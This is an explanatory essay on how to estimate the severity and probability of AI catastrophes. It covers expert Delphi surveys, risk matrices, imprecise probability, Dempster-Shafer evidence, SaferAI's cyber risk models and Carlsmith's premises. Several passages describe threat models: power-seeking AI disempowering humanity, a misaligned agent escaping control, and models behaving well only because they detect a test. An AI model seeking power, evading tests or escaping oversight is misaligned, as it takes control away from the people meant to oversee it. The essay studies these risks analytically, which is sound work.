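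The most serious omission came before any pricing, when Stix and colleagues required a dollar estimate for each scenario. This removed 28 of the 40 scenarios, including many of the outcomes whose size is hardest to judge. Extinction scenarios met the requirement easily because "everyone dies" is a clear outcome, and they acknowledge that this may distort the results. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, although two of their four extinction scenarios come from works about disempowerment by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith. Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is forever unable to determine its own future, and regards extinction as its most likely form. Stix and colleagues priced only the version in which everyone dies. If people survived without any say in a machine-run economy that kept growing, a measure based on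 economic loss might show no harm.

### Asking 272 experts

A Delphi study is an anonymous survey with several rounds. After each round, participants see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to misalignment. Experts judged severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of judges per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

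For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Saeri and colleagues described each level in ten areas. Three of these areas appear below, and the others are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
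| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
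| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule |

The financial column has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. In the original version, "catastrophic" began at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud found this too low, because cybercrime and some other harms already cost more than that each year, and research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or above. Saeri and colleagues raised the bound to $100 billion but kept five levels, because a sixth would have made the task harder for little gain in precision. Even the higher bound is low compared with the dollar estimates above, and ten of the 12 priced scenarios would count as catastrophic, all except the theft and the email assistant.

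Experts answered questions about two possible futures. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept these descriptions short to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

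Under business as usual, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. With severity levels scored from 1 to 5, dangerous capabilities in AI systems, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between developers or states tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49. The concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. With pragmatic mitigations, the average estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and from 21 to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10 per cent, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

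These figures are the beliefs of a panel of AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. A million deaths, or a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies, is enough for the top level, so the figures are not chances of extinction. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, including one that required 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for 2030. Some of the difference from the panel's figures comes from the definitions, and some probably comes from who answered.

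### What the spread means

Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on "substantial" and another puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic". Both answers have a mean of 3, but the first expert is confident that the harm will be moderate, while the second expects either almost no harm or a disaster. If the second expert is right, a planner who prepared for moderate harm will have prepared for the wrong outcome in either case.

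This kind of spread is a coarse version of Kaplan and Garrick's damage distribution, with five levels instead of a continuous axis. On average, the experts put substantial weight on the middle levels as well as the top one. Saeri and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about how large the harm will be rather than whether it will happen.

However, that average combines each expert's own uncertainty with disagreement between experts. If every expert splits the points evenly between the bottom and top levels, the panel's average is the same as if half the experts were sure of negligible harm and the other half were sure of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most in the tails, especially about how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed more about misalignment and other risks with no historical record than about risks such as cybercrime. At least part of the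 spread therefore reflects conflicting opinions, which a single average curve doesn't show.

### Ties, reversals and false sums

Many organisations combine severity and likelihood levels in a risk matrix, a grid whose coloured cells managers use to set priorities. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can mislead even when everybody fills them in correctly.

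One fault of grading by levels is that very unequal risks can get the same grade. The top level of the Delphi rubric includes both a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills all eight billion. The Bounded degree of loss of control runs from $1.4 billion to almost $550 trillion, a ratio of nearly 400,000 to one.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Say a company calls a probability high if it is over 50 per cent and a loss high if it is over $50 million. A 45 per cent chance of losing $45 million is low on both counts, so it gets a green cell. A 55 per cent chance of losing $10 million is high on probability, so it gets an amber cell and more urgent attention. But the green risk has an expected loss of about $20 million, compared with $5.5 million for the amber one. Cox showed that when more likely risks tend to be milder, such reversals can be so common that managers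 would do better to choose at random. AI risks seem to follow that pattern, with frequent small mishaps and rare grave ones.

Arithmetic on the level numbers causes further errors. An average treats the step from "negligible" to "minor" as equal to the step from "severe" to "catastrophic", although the upper step is far larger in dollars. Suppose one person splits their points evenly between "minor" and "catastrophic", and another splits them evenly between "substantial" and "severe". Both have a mean of 3.5, but going by the financial column, the first person's expected loss is at least $50 billion and the second's is at most about $5 billion.

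Ranking by mean severity may put two risks in the wrong order in the Delphi results. False information is among the top five risks by mean severity, with a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Misalignment is not in the top five, yet its chance of catastrophe under business as usual is about 17 per cent. If catastrophes account for most of the expected harm, and the two kinds are of similar size, misalignment should rank higher. Comparing the chances of catastrophe avoids this error but still ignores how large each catastrophe would be.

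The percentages cannot be combined into an overall risk either. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask about the risks jointly and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Several categories also overlap, so a bioweapon designed with AI help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

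Different harms at the same level may not be equally bad. The upper end of "substantial" equates 99 casualties with a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. The upper end of "severe" equates a million deaths with a loss of $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues concede that the columns may not match, and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The levels are more dependable within a column, where a higher level always means more deaths or a bigger loss.

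### What belongs at the top

Human extinction is at the top of both scales, though the top level of the Delphi rubric also includes lesser disasters. Whether anything could be worse is a moral question that can't be answered with dollar estimates.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom graded dangers by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. "Terminal" covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom extended the scope to all future generations and marked "hellish" as a possible degree of severity beyond "crushing".

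The usual argument for placing extinction at the top is that it prevents future lives as well as ending current ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors could rebuild and might have descendants for millions of years. If cost rises in proportion to deaths, the two wars are only 0.03 points apart on the dollar scale. People who think only harm to those already alive matters would consider that gap about right.

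Permanent disempowerment is harder to grade because it could mean very different lives. Chimpanzees do not control their species' future, whether they live in a protected forest or a laboratory cage, and the lives of humans controlled by machines might vary as widely. Most people would probably prefer a comfortable version to extinction. Even that version could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and how bad it would be depends on how much one values self-government and the achievements that would never happen.

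Vast and lasting suffering could be worse than either. If some lives are worse than never having lived, a universe full of them is worse than an empty one. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue that suffering risks, meaning risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. The victims might be humans, animals or, if software can suffer, digital minds.

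How much worse a future of intense misery is than extinction depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Suppose the best future is worth +100, an empty one 0 and a future of equally intense misery −100. Compared with the best future, extinction loses 100 and the miserable future loses twice that. People who give suffering extra weight would put the miserable future far below −100, and preventing it could then matter much more to them than preventing extinction. Sceptics answer that such futures depend on a long chain of speculation, including whether digital minds can have experiences at all. That is a reason to doubt that these futures are likely, but it doesn't change how bad they would be.

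Neither scale covers this outcome. The dollar scale ends with extinction. The Delphi rubric has no column for harm to animals or AI systems, so the torment of a billion digital minds might count as negligible. Saeri and colleagues included AI welfare among the 24 risks, but the experts struggled to apply the rubric to it, and the main charts omit the results. Saeri and colleagues caution that the low ratings do not mean the experts thought the risk unimportant.

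Some of the worst outcomes can be ranked without numbers. Disempowerment in misery is worse than disempowerment in comfort, and extinction after a century of torment is worse than extinction tomorrow. But people with different values will disagree about whether extinction is worse than permanent, dreary captivity, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Giving extinction, disempowerment and vast suffering separate labels is therefore safer than combining them in a single top grade. Measures against one may also do nothing about the others. An AI system built to keep humans alive above all else would make extinction less likely but could make disempowerment and vast suffering more likely.

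## How can uncertainty be stated without a single probability?

People disagree about which outcome would be worst, but many still put a single number on the chance of disaster. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in the same week the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, a caveat that is lost when only the number is quoted.

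### One number, several claims

Ten per cent is also the median answer in the newest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, asked without setting a deadline how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median was 5 per cent in 2023 and that the mean is now 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave one of at least 25 per cent.

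*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, but 2 per cent if it is slow. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 1 per cent with rapid progress and 0.08 per cent with slow progress. Someone who accepted the figures for 2100 and thought rapid and slow progress equally likely, with nothing in between, would give a single estimate of 6 per cent, which is too low if progress is rapid and too high if it is slow.

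The threshold of harm matters even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven forecasting record) said 70 per cent.

Results also depend on who answers. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a median answer in the 40 to 60 per cent range. In a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, described in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others said that too little is known to estimate it. The answer format matters too.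 In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and about one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in X".

A single number can also fail to show how unsure one person is. Suppose a forecaster is undecided between two accounts of how AI will develop, one implying a 0.01 per cent risk and the other 10 per cent. Weighting them equally gives an average of about 5 per cent, which comes almost entirely from the second account. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. The average is still the right figure for a single bet, but it misleads people who take it for a typical estimate or don't realise that one discovery could move it to 0.01 or 10 per cent.

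### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should stop relying on such estimates altogether. They start from the premise that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, and that a forecaster's number has no authority without the reasoning behind it. They then look for a method that could supply that reasoning.

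Insurers justify their estimates by counting past cases, but this requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They accept that similarity is a matter of degree, but they place AI extinction among the events least similar to any past case.

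A theory can sometimes substitute for past cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts nobody has observed. No such model exists for technological progress and governance.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants spent months trying to change one another's minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Their median was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation rather than quantitative models.

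They argue that a track record can't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, exposing the worse forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and around a trillion with another. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk run too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

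The conclusion applies only to public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as research. They think governments should choose policies that make sense under a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

### Replies from forecasters and Bayesians

The argument about track records is weaker than those huge numbers make it seem. The numbers are large because the thought experiment mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones. Checking only the rare events would take far fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events and none occurs, that is evidence, by the rule of three, that the forecasts are too high. The main obstacle is finding 300 events comparable to an AI takeover, so this premise depends on the one about reference classes.

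The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked the participants' answers to 38 short-term questions and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that, if anyone's numbers deserve weight, the superforecasters' do. But it doesn't show that either group can forecast extinction.

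Bayesians, who share Kaplan and Garrick's view of probability as a state of knowledge, object more fundamentally. They hold that a probability needs no reference class, so the lack of one can't make it illegitimate. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This criticism is partly mistaken, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only that these particular estimates are badly supported. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues against them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for long-run, rare or unique events can be useful for policy too.

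If risk estimates are too unreliable to justify a figure of 10 per cent, they are also too unreliable to justify 0.01 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is a judgement about the same unknown quantity. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That argument is persuasive if releasing a powerful model is a private act like publishing a book, but much less so if the release exposes other people to a danger they never accepted.

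### An interval from 1 to 40 per cent

Imprecise probability lets a person hold a set of probabilities instead of picking one. An analyst might decide that the evidence on some AI catastrophe rules out any probability below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent but does not favour any value in between.

The statistician Peter Walley explained such intervals through betting in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI causes a disaster of a specified size before 2035 that leaves people alive to collect. An analyst whose interval is 1% to 40% will buy the ticket at $1 or less and sell it at $40 or more. Between those prices, the analyst is not committed to buying or selling. A Bayesian has one fair price and will buy below it and sell above it.

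The analyst who gives the interval has not claimed that values near the middle are likelier than values near the ends, so the midpoint, 20.5 per cent, is not a best guess. Someone who did claim that would have a probability distribution over probabilities, which averages out to a single number. The interval also differs from the AI experts' middle range of 0.25 to 12 per cent, which summarises a survey and describes disagreement among people who may each have been quite sure of their own estimate.

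The set of probabilities can still support firm conclusions. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, whatever that chance is. Every probability in the set falls when the safeguard is added, so the analyst can be certain that it helps, even though the new interval of 0.5 to 20 per cent overlaps heavily with the old one of 1 to 40 per cent. When different probabilities in the set would make different actions best, the analyst needs a separate decision rule.

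New evidence changes every member of the set by Bayes' rule. In odds form, the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the disaster is coming with how probable it is if not. Say a test result is four times as likely in a world without the disaster. The lower end drops from 1 to about 0.25 per cent and the upper end from 40 to about 14 per cent. The interval is narrower in percentage points, but in odds the two ends are still 66 times apart. And a person who starts with every probability between 0 and 100 per cent never learns anything, because for any amount of evidence, the set includes starting points extreme enough to resist it.

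An analyst who cannot defend a single estimate of 10 per cent might give a range of 1 to 40 per cent instead, but then has to defend both end points. The analyst may have no good reason for choosing them over 0.5 and 50.

### Belief and Plausibility

A 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends a method that starts from the evidence. Suppose you want to know how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star, but you have seen only three of its sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three could be anything.

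Three of the six sides are visible, and one of those has a star. The natural estimate of 1/3 for the probability of a star assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Without that assumption, only one side in six is certain to have a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6. Two sides are known not to have one, which leaves four that could, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 corresponds to the three hidden sides. If they were turned over, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

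The mathematics comes from the statistician Arthur Dempster and from Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). An analyst divides a total weight of 1 among the possible outcomes, and can assign some of it to a group of outcomes without splitting it among them. The Belief in an outcome is the weight that supports it specifically. Its Plausibility is 1 minus the weight that counts against it.

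In an invented example, an analyst reviews the evidence on whether a misaligned AI agent's escape would end in catastrophe and assigns 0.05 to catastrophe, 0.35 to no catastrophe and 0.60 to "could be either". The Belief in catastrophe is 0.05 and its Plausibility is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. A minister would feel fairly safe hearing only the first figure and alarmed hearing only the second, but the gap of 0.60 between them shows that most of the question is still open.

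Suppose the analyst then gets a second, independent body of evidence, perhaps from exercises in which responders hunt down escaped agents. The exercises go well, so the analyst assigns a weight of 0.40 to no catastrophe and leaves 0.60 undecided. Dempster's rule combines the two bodies of evidence by multiplying each weight in the first by each weight in the second. Catastrophe gets 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. No catastrophe keeps the 0.35 from the first body and gains 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 where the first is undecided and the second is not, for a total of 0.59. Undecided gets 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. The remaining 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 is a contradiction, because the first body supports catastrophe and the second supports no catastrophe. The rule discards that 0.02 and divides the other weights by 0.98 so that they sum to 1.

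The last row below shows what would happen if the exercises went badly and the 0.40 counted towards catastrophe instead.

| Evidence (invented) | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First body alone | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| With successful exercises | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| With failed exercises | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The gap shrinks in both cases because the analyst knows more, although the news is good in one and bad in the other. A single probability can't show these two changes separately.

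CSET suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence for any AI risk is, and how strong the evidence against it is. Asking takes almost no effort and would improve most discussions of the subject. The numbers are harder to defend. In the die example, each side gets a sixth of the weight because the six sides are equal. The 0.05 in the AI example has no similar basis, and is as much a matter of judgement as any forecaster's 10 per cent.

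### Where the methods go wrong

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case where Dempster's rule gives an absurd answer. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99 per cent sure of meningitis and the other is 99 per cent sure of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule assigns it a Belief of 1, meaning certainty. In the same way, combining the views of two experts who both thought extinction very unlikely, but disagreed completely about what would happen instead, could produce a Belief in extinction of 1.

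Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Each doctor has ruled out the other's favoured diagnosis, and if both are right, only the tumour is left. If each doctor moves two percentage points from the favoured diagnosis to "undecided", the Belief in a tumour falls from 1 to about 0.013. So the rule is safe only when experts admit they could be wrong, and the result can depend heavily on how much doubt they admit.

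A more common problem in assessing AI risk is that the bodies of evidence aren't independent. If the analyst in the invented case combines the first assessment with an exact copy, the gap falls from 0.60 to 0.37, as much as it did with the successful exercises, even though the copy adds no evidence. AI experts read the same papers and study the same incidents, so combining their opinions by this rule would make them look much better informed than they are.

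Sets of probabilities have a problem called dilation, which the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993. Suppose your probability that responders could remove an entrenched agent runs from 10 to 90 per cent. A colleague who knows the answer tosses a fair coin out of your sight, so your probability for heads is 50 per cent. The colleague then tells you truthfully that the coin and the answer match, meaning either heads and yes, or tails and no. Heads is now as probable as yes, so your probability for heads also runs from 10 to 90 per cent. A report of a mismatch would have given you the same interval, so you could have known in advance that either report would leave you less certain about the coin.

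Critics take this as proof that something is wrong, since true information should not make a reasonable person worse informed. Defenders reply that the report links the coin to a question you know little about. Safety tests may sometimes have this effect. A clean result could leave a careful analyst with a wider interval than before if nobody can tell whether the model behaved well only because it detected the test.

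### Does a decision reveal a probability anyway?

Many Bayesians think there is no need to avoid a single probability, because people have to act and their choices reveal the probabilities they hold. Imagine a regulator deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a possible $100 billion loss. If the regulator cares only about expected cost, buying the safeguard implies a probability of at least 1 per cent, and refusing it implies at most 1 per cent. If the regulator would pay $1 billion but not $2 billion, the probability must be between 1 and 2 per cent. Enough choices of this kind would narrow it to a single number, even if the regulator claims to be deeply uncertain.

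In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief through choices. Bruno de Finetti argued that beliefs should obey the laws of probability because people whose beliefs don't can accept bets that are certain to lose money. For example, someone who pays $40 for a ticket worth $100 if a disaster happens, and $70 for one worth $100 if it doesn't, spends $110 to collect $100. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they assign a single probability to every event.

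De Finetti's argument assumes that a person will buy and sell a bet at the same price, so it does not apply to the analyst who gives an interval. Someone who buys only at $1 or less and sells only at $40 or more never accepts a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Savage's proof assumes that a person can rank any two options, and Keynes denied something close to this. A regulator who cannot rank two options still has to act, but the choice may then reflect a legal duty, a habit or a coin toss.

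Daniel Ellsberg challenged another of Savage's axioms in 1961, with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. Most would also rather win if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black. In the second, yellow wins either way, so only red and black matter. That choice therefore implies that black is more likely than red.

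In both cases, people choose the bet whose odds they know, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow". An interval describes their position well, with the probability of red at exactly 1/3 and that of black anywhere from 0 to 2/3. So we cannot infer a single probability from at least some decisions. Savage's followers regard this pattern of choices as a mistake to correct, but Ellsberg reported that several sophisticated people, including Savage himself, stood by their choices after thinking it over.

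The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that a player who tosses a coin to choose between black and yellow has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn, and so has no reason to pay extra to bet on red. This works because the player is free to bet on either colour. A government can't use a coin toss to choose whether it would benefit from an AI catastrophe or suffer from it, so it still faces the unknown odds.

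A Bayesian can also account for the difference between red and black while giving each a single probability. Both start at 1/3, but if someone draws 20 balls, replacing each one, and none is black, the estimate for black falls sharply while the estimate for red stays the same. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser propose that analysts report this sensitivity to new information along with the probability, the quality of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. A minister who hears "Ten per cent, but next year's tests could move it to 1 or to 40" learns that it may be worth paying for the tests before making any decision that can't be reversed.

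## How are imagined scenarios turned into estimates of loss?

Risk modelling starts with a description of how a particular harm could come about. An analyst writes out the steps, estimates each one separately and combines the estimates into a figure for the loss. A critic who thinks the total is wrong can then point to the step responsible. A single probability, such as a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, does not describe the catastrophe or estimate the damage.

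SaferAI, a research organisation, published three papers in December 2025 on how to turn AI risk scenarios into estimates of loss. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as a combination of scenario building, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They argue that current practice mostly stops at measuring what AI models can do. Those capabilities are a source of risk, but testing for them doesn't produce an estimate of harm.

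Much of the method comes from nuclear engineering. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as the storm that cut a power plant's supply in the precursor example, and branches forward according to whether each safeguard holds.

### Six steps to a dollar figure

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI.

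The analyst first chooses the scenarios. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possibilities, far too many to model. The researchers dropped implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded military target, and favoured types of attack that had happened often. They also included some novel elements. The cyber study ended with nine scenarios.

The second step splits each scenario into factors:

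annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Analysts split the chance of success further into stages, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics from real attacks. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI capability. But a fine breakdown leaves out any route the analyst failed to list, while an expert estimating a broad stage can draw on everything they know about how often it succeeds by any route. Experts may also picture different routes, in which case their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen.

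In the third step, the analyst estimates the loss without AI, mostly from past attacks, and a specialist reviews the figures. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of past cases.

The fourth and fifth steps add the effect of AI. The cyber study used scores on two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench, as its indicators. An expert takes one problem, supposes it is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, and estimates how likely a criminal group with that system would be to develop a certain kind of malware. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value falls within that range. The experts then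 discuss their answers and estimate again. Repeating this for about five problems of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating test scores to risk.

The last step combines the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors that depend on it. Each factor has a separate set of probabilities for each combination of states of the factors it depends on. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value for each factor from the experts' distributions, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of losses.

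Because the factors are multiplied together, small increases in each can produce a large increase in expected loss. Suppose that, without AI, ten criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5 per cent of attacks succeed and each success costs $3 million. The expected loss is $30 million a year. Now suppose that, with AI, 12 groups each attempt 25 attacks a year, 8 per cent succeed and each success costs $3.5 million. The expected loss rises to $84 million a year, almost three times as much, although no factor grew by more than 60 per cent.

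Errors in the factors also multiply. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of roughly four. If all four are wrong by that much in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 16.

### Results of the cyber study

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect in one of the nine scenarios. Because experts are scarce and their time is expensive, Murray and colleagues also used large language models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

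In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated loss. The estimate was significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every problem in both test sets. AI did not consistently help either amateurs or skilled attackers more, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. These results do not cover systems more capable than the hypothetical one, because it already has the maximum score on both test sets.

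The human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. They also differed more as the hacking problem got harder, so the damage from the most capable systems was among the estimates they agreed on least. The language models gave probabilities close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, and the models expressed less uncertainty.

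Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, which is harder when estimates are expressed in words such as "significant". The comparisons between scenarios may be more useful than the totals, though both depend on the same estimates.

### From a worst case to a family of curves

An analyst can do less than a full simulation. *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996), by the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, distinguishes six levels at which an analysis can treat uncertainty. At level 0, the analyst only identifies the hazard, which is enough if removing it is cheap. Level 1 gives the worst case, and level 2 a plausible upper bound, such as the largest flood a dam's designers think they need to consider. Level 3 gives a best estimate. Level 4 gives a risk curve of the kind Kaplan and Garrick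 wanted, and level 5 gives a family of such curves, one for each expert or each theory of how the harm comes about.

The lower levels are of little use for assessing a misaligned agent. At level 1, the worst case is human extinction for any system capable enough to worry about, so a fairly safe system gets the same result as a reckless one. The level 2 result depends entirely on what the analyst considers plausible. At level 3, the best estimate could be a modest cleanup cost even if there were a 5 per cent chance of millions of deaths.

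Level 5 is the most informative because it separates two kinds of uncertainty. Each curve shows how losses would vary by chance if one theory were right, and the distance between the curves shows how much the losses depend on which theory is right. If one group of experts expects escapes to be easily contained and another expects them to be unstoppable, a minister would see two curves far apart instead of a single average like the Delphi panel's.

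The cyber study ran the simulation separately for each expert, which could have produced several risk curves, but it then pooled the results. It also expressed risk as expected damage per year, so the spread in its results represents the experts' uncertainty about that average. The spread leaves out the variation between quiet and disastrous years, which a risk curve would show.

### Long chains and Carlsmith's premises

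If a scenario has six steps and each has a probability of 0.5, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. If each has a probability of 0.9, it is 53 per cent. An expert who calls every step "fairly likely" could mean 0.5 or 0.9.

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith broke the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns advanced AI agents that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry those plans out.

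| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
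| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

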